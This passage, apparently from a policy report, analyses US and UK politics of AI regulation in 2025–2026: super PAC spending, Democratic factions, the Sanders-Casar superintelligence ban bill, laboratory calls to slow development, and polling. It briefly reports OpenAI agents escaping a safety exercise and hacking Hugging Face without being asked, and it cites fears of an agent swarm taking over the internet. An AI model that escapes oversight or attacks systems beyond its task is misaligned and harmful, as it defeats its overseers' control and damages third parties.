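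Practically all of the $8.2 million that Citation Needed lists as Leading the Future's opposition spending went against Bores. The network reported almost none against Wiener or anyone else. It may have spared Wiener because he was too well known in San Francisco to be an easy target, or because it thought making an example of Bores was enough. Both explanations seem more likely than that it was satisfied with SB 53. It did accept the RAISE Act once Hochul had brought it closer to the California law, but Wiener's SB 1047 had been stricter than anything that passed in New York.

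The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. In his campaign for the state senate, he made an issue of AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money. He won in June and said he would keep working on AI. His case matters because he defied a president of his own party, though a Utah state senate race has much lower stakes than a race for Congress.

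Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who had co-sponsored Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems, unseated Republican congressman Gabe Evans in November. Larsen's group spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in his primary, and Public First spent $600,000 against Evans, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Democrats did well across the country, so Rutinel might have won without this spending.

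Mike Rogers, the Michigan Republican who came closest of any Senate candidate to asking for a pause, lost to the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed. Rogers had called for slower development, which evidently didn't put off Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group that elsewhere paid for an ad promoting the technology. He had just over $1 million of support from the group. It is hard to blame his position on AI for his defeat in a year when so many Republicans lost.

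None of these candidates had proposed a law to halt frontier training. Leading the Future did not spend significantly on the members of Congress who did, such as Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar with their bill to ban superintelligence. The political consequences of championing a pause are therefore still unknown. The network may have seen no need to attack a bill that had little chance of passing.

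### Cheap support in Britain

British politicians risk much less by taking a position on superintelligence. ControlAI, a London nonprofit, spent 2025 meeting MPs and peers one by one and asking them to sign a short statement. The statement warned that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and called on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had signed, including Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister.

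Browne and Goldsmith sit in the Lords, so they never face voters. Members of the Commons do face voters, but British law limits what outside groups can spend for or against a candidate, so nobody could run an $8 million campaign against a backbencher. Labour had promised AI regulation in its 2024 manifesto, which made it easier for Labour members to sign. None of the largest American AI companies is headquartered in a British constituency.

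The campaign shows that many politicians will express concern when someone explains the subject to them and they have little to lose. It is weaker evidence that they would vote for a ban, because the statement called for regulation and did not commit signatories to vote for any bill. Still, because ControlAI did not wait for a party to act first, it now has a list of politicians it can ask for further support.

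### What the money achieved in November

Both networks had excellent records before the general election. CNBC found in July that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had primaries still to come. Public First's only losing candidate was Bores. Hunt told Axios that his network was "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

Many of those champions were never in danger of losing. Think Big spent nearly $300,000 on Val Hoyle, an Oregon congresswoman who won her primary with 78 percent of the vote, and more on Jimmy Panetta of California, who had no serious opponent, according to New Jersey Globe's *All of a sudden, the AI industry is spending big*. Such races can inflate a super PAC's win rate. Fairshake claimed 86 wins in 93 races in 2026. White calculates that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite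 and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

The industry's money can buy goodwill without changing election results. A member of Congress in a safe seat has the same vote as one from a swing district, will probably serve longer, and may remember who helped. But this doesn't show that opposing the industry ends careers, which would require the industry to beat candidates who could otherwise have won.

In the general election the AI networks mostly avoided such contests. Five days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told him that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centers. Part of the explanation may also be that in a safe district the primary is the only contest worth paying for. But the networks also cut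 their spending on congressional races sharply after the primaries, which fits Claypool's view better.

Leading the Future's groups made their largest bet in a competitive race on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, spending about $5 million. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Public First described the election as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The group's own record was mixed, because it had spent $960,000 on an Alabama Republican who won his primary and then lost.

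White's figure of $250 million combines the spending of the crypto and AI industries. AI super PACs account for about $79 million of it, spread over 68 House and Senate seats. By the morning after the election, 12 competitive races had a result, and the side that the two industries backed had lost nine of them. The industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those 12 races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But crypto groups spent $64 million of the losing money in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a return to the Senate. White's figures for each race show that AI groups spent a total of only about $7 million backing losing candidates. Most AI money was never at much risk in November, so the results are better evidence of the crypto industry's ability to punish its critics than of the AI industry's.

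Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the groups pushing for faster AI had struggled to turn spending into victories. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Does the threat still work?

Brown's return weakens the threat most. He was the example that made Fairshake famous, and he won after the industry spent more against him than it had ever spent on a single race. A legislator who wants to regulate AI can now point to him, Fiefia, and the RAISE Act co-sponsor who won the Manhattan seat.

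But Bores is still the only person Leading the Future seriously tried to defeat, and he lost. Politicians tend to be cautious, and some will give his loss more weight than arguments about Lasher's endorsements. The November results also came in an unusually good year for Democrats, and the network had spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. Its candidates may do better in a different year.

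State legislatures are a better place to look for an effect because they have passed most AI laws and state campaigns are cheaper. Super PACs funded by Meta were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates in 2026, according to reporting cited by the Arizona Capitol Times. That is more than Leading the Future spent on all its federal races.

Deterrence is hard to measure because it mostly results in bills that are never introduced. Researchers could compare how many strict AI bills state legislators wrote before and after August 2025, and whether those planning to run for Congress became less willing to be lead sponsors. They would have to separate fear of super PACs from fear of the White House, which was pressing Republicans in the same months, and allow for growing public anger about AI, which gave legislators a reason to write more bills.

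### Other costs

Voters may not reward a champion enough to make up for these risks. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57 percent of respondents said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, even though its importance had grown faster than any other issue's. A legislator who spends a year on an AI bill has less time for housing or health care, which more people vote on.

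By early June, Anthropic employees had given Bores $186,000, Google employees $73,800 and OpenAI employees $57,500, so some of the people whose work his law regulated were helping to fund his campaign. They might give less to a candidate who wanted to halt that work.

Party leaders can punish a member more quietly than a super PAC. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, told CNBC in July that overriding state AI laws was "going to be the foundation of anything we do", so a Republican who defended those laws was opposing someone who helped decide which bills came to a vote. Wiener ran into similar trouble with Democrats in 2024, when Pelosi publicly opposed SB 1047.

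Some colleagues and reporters also find the subject faintly ridiculous. Brown and colleagues wrote a sympathetic account of the RAISE Act, but even they described an AI-caused nuclear meltdown as a scenario that had previously existed only in science fiction. Most legislators avoid this reaction by talking about children, fraud or electricity bills, so the public hears less about the danger that a pause is meant to prevent.

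Of the political risks these legislators face, the threat to local jobs is the hardest to dismiss. A data center brings construction work and tax revenue to a district, and a frontier laboratory employs well-paid people who vote there. In Utah, Representative Blake Moore declined to oppose Stratos, a huge data center project that had angered many residents because of how much water it would need. He emphasized national security and asked for local people to have a say, and he beat a primary challenger who had tried to make the project a central issue. A member who called for a national pause would have to defend it both to voters who wanted such projects and to the companies building them.

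## Democratic divisions over AI, 2024 to the 2026 election

Democrats agreed more easily on which AI policies to oppose than on what to propose instead. In July 2025 every Democrat in the Senate voted to let states keep their AI laws. But the party includes electricians who build data centers, antitrust lawyers who want to weaken the companies that own them, and a few legislators who fear that humanity will lose control of AI. In September 2026, after the heads of several leading laboratories had called for slower development, congressional Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent. They were split on whether to stop AI development, Basu reported, and had no doctrine to counter Trump's.

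Some of these differences had appeared early, in the 2024 debate over SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Several unions supported the bill, while Silicon Valley Democrats such as Ro Khanna asked the governor to veto it. The groups described below overlap, and Bernie Sanders belongs to at least two.

### What each group thinks is wrong

"Abundance" Democrats think government has made it too hard to build homes, power lines and laboratories. They tend to worry more about missing AI's benefits than about building it too fast. The name comes from *Abundance*, a 2025 book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. It opens with an imagined 2050 in which AI has helped shorten the working week and the public shares in the profits.

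Their best argument is that delay also harms people. If better AI would bring forward a cancer drug by five years, people the drug would have saved would die during a five-year pause. Data centers might also pay for power lines and clean energy that the country needs anyway. In Congress, Josh Harder of California founded the bipartisan Build America Caucus in 2025 to speed up construction. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado publicly expressed reservations when he signed his state's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems, and a year later he favored a federal halt to state AI laws.

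None of this commits the group to a view on frontier training, since someone can support building houses faster and still want superintelligence developed more slowly. Klein wrote in 2023 that society must either adapt to AI much faster or make an enforceable decision to slow it down, and in October 2025 he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky at length about the risk of human extinction from AI.

Unions mostly worry about lost jobs and about managers who use software to hire, watch and fire people. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, published principles for AI that put workers first. Under its president, Liz Shuler, it asked for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses at work and a role for workers in developing the technology. The case for these demands holds even when AI works as intended, because a chatbot can still replace a call-center worker,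 and the company that gains owes her nothing. Unions can also cite the contract that Hollywood's writers won in 2023 after striking for almost five months, which limits how studios use AI.

Sanders has made the same case in Congress. In a speech on February 25, 2026, he called AI and robotics part of "the most profound technological revolution in world history" (Congressional Record, 2026). His committee staff had estimated in October 2025 that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. That figure deserves little weight because the staff used ChatGPT to help produce it. In June 2026 he proposed a public wealth fund that the largest AI companies would finance through a one-time tax on their stock.

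Some Democrats in office have resisted labor's program on AI. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which California's unions had sponsored to stop employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire someone. Unions also disagree among themselves. Electricians and pipefitters build data centers, and the national federation of construction unions has welcomed the work. Halting construction would take jobs from these workers to protect jobs elsewhere.

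Anti-monopoly Democrats object to a few companies owning the chips, data and money that AI depends on. Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, until January 2025. That month its staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could tie AI developers to their partners and make it harder for others to get computing power. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden questioned Microsoft and Google about the partnerships in April. Anti-monopoly Democrats argue that whoever controls AI will set its price, decide what it is used for, and have the money to defeat any politician who objects. In their view, perfectly safe AI would make this worse because more people would depend on it.

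Many in this group distrust talk of extinction. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that companies use the idea of human-level AI as a myth to close off debate. If AI is considered so dangerous that only licensed companies may build it, the companies giving the warnings would probably get the licenses. This suspicion is reasonable, since Sam Altman proposed licensing in 2023. It applies less well to a pause, which would stop the leading laboratories while smaller ones caught up, though it would also prevent anyone from overtaking them.

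The smallest group worries mainly about losing control of AI. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the office of Rep. Brad Sherman of California, addresses the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives, rather than its use as a tool. Sherman describes research on preventing this as virtually nonexistent, which is an exaggeration, though companies do spend far more on making AI powerful. In November 2025, after Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model, Senator Chris Murphy warned that AI would destroy the country unless Congress made regulation a priority. Ted Lieu's "kill switch" bill comes from the same concern. The strongest argument for addressing this risk first is that a later Congress can tax a monopoly or retrain the unemployed only if people are still in charge.

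In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Bernie Sanders moved within a few lines from AI's effects on work and politics to a "very real fear" that superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, also linked economic concerns to safety. In an interview quoted in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026), he called his party "in the wilderness" on AI and wanted Democrats to become "AI populists". He said they should stand with workers who suspected that AI would "make a few billionaires into trillionaires" and leave everyone else poorer and less safe.

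The table gives each group's position on five policies. "Unknown" means that the position of the group as a whole is unclear. It does not imply opposition or indifference.

| Group | Pause | Superintelligence ban | Mandatory testing | Liability for harm | Data-center moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably against, since it wants faster building |
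| Labor | Unknown | Unknown | Some unions backed the outside audits in SB 1047 | Some unions backed SB 1047, which let the state sue developers | Split, because construction unions gain from the work |
| Anti-monopoly | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, though Warren has investigated data centers' effect on power bills |
| Loss of control | Sanders and Casar in favor, others unknown | Sanders and Casar in favor, others unknown | Sanders and Casar want federal approval before release | Unknown | Sanders in favor, others unknown |

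### A halt to data centers as a way to slow AI

Sanders first tried to slow AI by stopping data center construction. On March 25, 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill to impose a national moratorium on new AI data centers. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would keep the moratorium in place until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the bill would also forbid companies to upgrade data centers, and the moratorium would end only if a law expressly ended it.

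Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez presented the data center moratorium as a response to AI's dangers and its use of land and power. A draft of the bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) cited the 2023 pause letter and the later call to prohibit superintelligence. His office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* also quoted industry leaders. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too.

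Companies could go on training in existing data centers, so the moratorium might slow them only after a year or two, if the next generation of models needed larger sites. Better algorithms and foreign data centers would weaken the effect. The moratorium's advantage was political, because public concern about AI's environmental effects was growing. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) cites a poll in which 53 percent of Americans were very or extremely concerned about these effects, up from 41 percent a year earlier, with Democrats accounting for much of the increase. The proposal also set Sanders against the construction unions, usually his allies.

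### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 3, 2026, Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Sanders referred to an attack that summer in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors wanted to "stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". The phrase could appeal to both anti-monopoly Democrats and people who fear losing control of AI.

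They introduced the full text on September 23. It combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing system, each of which would cover different machines.

The permanent ban would apply to superintelligence, which the bill defines either as systems that outperform people at most mental tasks or as systems that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The sponsors' September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), set a lower threshold, including systems that "match or exceed" human abilities or that someone could easily modify to do so. Accounts of the later text mention only systems that exceed human abilities. If the sponsors changed this on purpose, AI that only matches human abilities would fall outside the first definition, though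 other parts of the bill might still cover it.

The bill would also prohibit systems that show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and one is enough. They include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
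- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company. A rule like this makes sense because a ban that applied only to finished superintelligence would depend on someone recognizing it in time, and by then the machine might be able to resist. The precursor rule is meant to stop developers earlier, while a regulator could still act.

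The temporary pause would start at once and cover work on systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order and in SB 1047, and the same figure the European Union uses to identify general-purpose models with systemic risks. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so its length would depend heavily on the president. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it by quickly appointing people who wrote permissive rules.

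After the pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that they would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A scientific board would advise the department, which would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

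Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases. In their announcement, the sponsors also proposed a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes as forced dissolution. Such penalties address the risk that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

### Who supported the ban

Early accounts of the bill named only Sanders and Casar as sponsors. Casar leads the party's organized left wing in the House, so his support gave the idea more standing among Democrats than a lone senator could. However, he sponsored the bill as an individual, not on behalf of his caucus. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reported that progressives in Congress saw the ban as a top priority for potential presidential candidates as well as for legislators. "Candidates have got to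 start talking about it now," Sanders said.

Some of the bill's endorsements came from employees of the companies it would restrict. Cappelletti reported that Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking for himself, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games." These endorsements make it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who don't understand AI, but they brought no votes in Congress.

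Others who took the danger seriously did not fully support the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, was more critical. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepted that the country needed an AI agency and might need a pause lasting several years, but he opposed a permanent ban that the United States adopted alone. He was responding to the announcement, before the full text appeared, but the final bill kept both features. The bill partly addressed the second objection by directing the government to seek the same ban abroad, but American companies would have to stop whether or not other countries agreed.

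### Would the bill outlaw today's AI?

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) made the most damaging criticism of the bill, drawing largely on the sponsors' own words. Sanders and Casar said in their press release that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities as forbidden traits, so if the sponsors are right about current models, it would make possessing those models a crime.

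The libertarian magazine also objected that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which makes it harder for a developer to plead ignorance. The wording about AI research adds to the uncertainty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at certain tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of the company's own use of AI in research. People could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

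Casar's closest reply to the article predates it. He told reporters in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks he wants to ban every chatbot or hospital scanner, but it doesn't address the concern about the most capable models, which are the ones likely to show the listed traits. The trait of deceiving humans could also apply to less capable models, because ordinary chatbots will tell a convincing lie if a user asks for one.

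The sponsors could reply that this is the purpose of the bill, since models that already break into computers are too dangerous to keep. But that would go much further than a pause, which would let companies keep using the models they already had. Voters who like the idea of slowing down might not want to lose a tool they use every day. A narrower bill could avoid the problem by setting a minimum level for each trait or by exempting models released before a certain date.

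In an interview released on November 11, after the election, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. Asked how it would work, he referred to the longer September bill. That bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, so a skinny bill would have to add a definition.

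### The milder offers

Other Democrats responded to the same alarm with more familiar measures. Ruben Gallego, a senator from Arizona, wanted a bipartisan select committee on AI with subpoena power. It could have forced companies to hand over test results and internal warnings, which Congress needed and did not have. Select committees usually investigate and leave lawmaking to others, however, and companies could have kept training models during a year of hearings.

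Chris Van Hollen of Maryland demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews. As a senator in the minority, he couldn't compel this, but the demand was specific and OpenAI could have met it at once. Maria Cantwell wanted independent testing, Lori Trahan stood by the disclosure bill she had drafted with Jay Obernolte, and Amy Klobuchar was still negotiating with John Thune. Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

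Governors looking ahead to the 2028 presidential election also acted on AI. Newsom signed an order on September 18 to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI four days later. None of these proposals would require a general halt to training. They differ in who would examine a model and whether anyone could act on the result.

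The party's leaders treated AI as urgent but did not choose among the proposals. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called his members to a meeting on September 15 to debate what to do. Barack Obama was privately urging Democrats to make AI a top priority. His interest could help people like Sanders get attention, since ambitious politicians see a subject as respectable when a former president takes it up. But Democrats could make AI a priority and still back any of the proposals above, and Obama's private appeal did not publicly commit anyone.

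### Why urgency did not produce one policy

Several of the remedies conflict with one another. A data-center moratorium takes work from construction unions and offends Democrats who want to build faster. Licensing alarms people who think it would protect the biggest companies. Rules on hiring software do almost nothing to address fears of superintelligence, and a pause on training would not stop existing software from replacing workers. A leader who picked one of these in September would have annoyed part of the party seven weeks before the election. Testing and disclosure upset the fewest people, which is probably why so many of the offers were some version of them.

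Democrats also had little need to settle on one plan. Republicans controlled both houses and Trump could veto anything that passed, so no Democratic bill was likely to become law before January. Legislators could therefore introduce their ideal bills without working out who would vote for them. Presidential hopefuls had a further reason to keep their plans separate, because endorsing a rival's proposal would not help them stand out.

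Shortage of time explains less, because the party had divided along some of the same lines over SB 1047 two years earlier, when nobody was in a hurry. Still, the ban was first announced only two months before the election, which is very little time for a new federal department.

Alarm over AI in 2026 led to the first serious bill for a pause, backed by a well-known senator and the head of a large caucus. Most other prominent Democrats offered milder, competing proposals. This suggests that they had reasons to avoid a halt, and that novelty was not the main reason neither party had adopted the pause in 2023. But seven weeks is a short time to judge by, and the Democrats could not have passed a pause even if they had wanted one.

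Casar's priorities suggest that the pause had to compete with many other issues. The day after the election, he said he wanted the first ten bills of the new House to focus on "costs and healthcare and corruption" (Lacy 2026, in *The Progressive Agenda*). A week later he called the narrower bill on self-improving AI "a really important priority".

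## Laboratory warnings, the midterms and the new majority, September to December 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed with him the same day. On November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress. More powerful people than ever before were repeating part of the pause campaigners' argument, but neither the executives nor the leaders of the new majority called for a halt.

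### What the laboratories asked for

Pressure to slow down had been building inside AI companies. In July, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools to deliberately pace AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, were among them. The signatories wanted industry and government to have the option of buying time, but did not ask anyone to use it yet. In early September, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, warning of possible doom. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) described that as the week the safety debate reached the wider public.

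Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for wanting more caution. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

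1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A company could therefore keep training more capable models as long as it took enough time to make each one safe and the evaluators confirmed this. A very strict limit on the rate of progress would come close to a pause, but he expected progress would "still seem fast".

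He also thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but the time could also have been used outside the laboratory. Legislatures could have spent 2023 and 2024 creating a regulator, and governments could have worked out how to inspect one another's data centers. Three years later, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* complained that the world still lacked such tools.

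Anthropic's requests to the government were more familiar. Its policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and for a national law that would require testing and let the government block unsafe models. In November, Amodei (2026) followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. He argued that the size of the danger depends on how people build AI as well as whether they build it.

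### Sacks and Johnson tell the companies to go ahead

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, replied "go ahead". According to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he acknowledged that he couldn't see what the companies saw in their laboratories and said he would support a decision to slow down. But he told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", and suggested that they feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the subject was "becoming a panic".

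Mike Johnson, the House speaker, gave several reasons for leaving the matter to the companies. He said they could stop whenever they liked, disagreed about what the safeguards should be, and knew more about the technology than Congress did (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). He also said that China would overtake the United States during a moratorium. He told NBC that he would call the House back for a vote "if we had a solution".

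On September 29 House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNBC that he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary (Stan, 2026, *'I hope it's voluntary'*). Hours later he joined Trump, members of the Cabinet and AI executives at the White House. Afterward he predicted that the gathering would go down as one of the most historic ever (Johnson, 2026, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*).

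Sacks was right that a company can slow down by itself. OpenAI had said in August that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. But a company that slows down alone can't make its rivals follow, and it may lose customers and staff to them. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. So the companies did need permission, or a law, to slow down together.

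Sacks's reply is stronger as a criticism of how little the laboratories did on their own. Anthropic's September essay made only one new unilateral promise, which was to admit evaluators. This would help outsiders check a slowdown, but it did not commit the company to delay any model.

### An ally with something to sell

A movement gains a lot from allies inside the industry it wants to restrain. AI executives know what their unreleased models can do, and they seem to be speaking against their own interests when they call those models dangerous. Their statements get press coverage and can influence politicians who would not meet an activist, as Amodei's essay influenced Mike Rogers in Michigan. Altman had told senators in 2023 that he did not want a pause, so the campaigners became harder to dismiss when he agreed that the industry should slow down.

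But the executives also had commercial reasons to want rules. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, called him the most annoying chief executive in the country. The agreement between rivals was also less independent than it looked, since Anthropic was renting a great deal of data-center capacity from Musk. OpenAI's president had helped fund the super PAC that opposed Alex Bores.

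Some of this suspicion goes too far. A slowdown would cost the leading companies sales while they are spending heavily on data centers, and Altman said he would delay selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. An executive who wants a commercial advantage can also be right about the danger. Outside evidence, such as the evaluator METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, is a better guide to the danger than guesses about motives.

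For campaigners, a greater risk is that the executives will replace the demand for a pause with a weaker one. A senator who wants to do something about AI can now support "pacing", cite the head of Anthropic, and vote for outside evaluators. Reagan similarly weakened the nuclear freeze in 1982 by endorsing a rival resolution that also contained the word "freeze". Companies can also withdraw voluntary commitments when competition gets tougher. One test of how far an industry ally will go is whether it would support a law that could stop its next training run. Heck's proposal would let the government block unsafe models, but Amodei ruled out a general halt.

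### Which party voters trusted on AI

The warnings gave both parties a chance to win voters' trust, and four polls in the second half of September seem to disagree about which one did. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported that Republicans led by 42 percent to 40 in a New York Times/Siena poll, a lead within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a "significant advantage". Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had them 13 points ahead. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that few people trusted either party.

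| Poll | Date | Sample | Democrats | Republicans | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena (Rothschild) | Released September 15 | Voters | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Rasmussen Reports | September 16–17 and 20 | 1,074 likely voters | "Significant advantage" | Behind | |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | 23% | 21% | 39% trusted neither, 17% gave other answers |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 29 | Registered voters | 42% | 29% | 13% saw no difference, 16% had no opinion |

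Much of the disagreement among the polls comes from the answers they offered. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent said that neither party could be trusted to do a good job. Quinnipiac asked which party would do better and counted "no difference" only when voters volunteered it, so some people who trusted neither party probably named the one they disliked less. Among those who chose a party, Democrats practically tied with Republicans in the AP-NORC poll (52 percent) and the Times poll (49 percent), but led in Quinnipiac's (59 percent).

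Quinnipiac's result may mostly reflect the Democrats' general popularity at the time. Its respondents preferred a Democratic House by 51 percent to 39, a lead almost as large as the one on AI. General popularity doesn't explain the Times poll, in which Democrats led by 7 to 10 points on the economy, the cost of living, immigration and the deficit but trailed slightly on AI. Most of the Times interviews must have taken place before September 14, when Trump called the danger of AI a hoax, so his posts may have hurt his party afterwards. If they did, the effect was probably modest, because AP-NORC still found a near tie two weeks later.

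By late September the Democrats were level with the Republicans or somewhat ahead on AI, but they did not own the issue in Petrocik's sense. Of the seven issues Quinnipiac asked about, AI had the lowest score for each party and the highest share of people with no opinion. Opinion also differed sharply by age in the Times poll, where Republicans led on AI by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30.

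The word "handle" also makes it unclear what people wanted. Voters who trust Republicans to handle AI may be thinking of competition with China, while those who trust Democrats may be thinking of electricity bills. None of these questions was about which party would do better at pausing AI.

Voters agreed much more about AI itself. In the AP-NORC poll, which had a margin of error of 2.9 points, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while 8 percent said too slowly. About eight in ten thought the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers, with similar shares in both parties. Democrats and Republicans differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries. Only 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI. People who thought AI was developing too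 quickly may have wanted it to slow somewhat rather than stop.

### What voters chose in November

The Democrats' victory had several causes, and AI was probably not the main one. About seven weeks before the election, *Democrats gaining advantage ahead of midterms as Trump's ratings sink* (Hurley and Schmidt, 2026) attributed the party's growing lead largely to frustration with Trump's handling of the economy. The war with Iran also made him unpopular at home and abroad, and Rasmussen Reports found in September that half of voters rated his Iran policy "poor". Quinnipiac put his overall approval at 34 percent.

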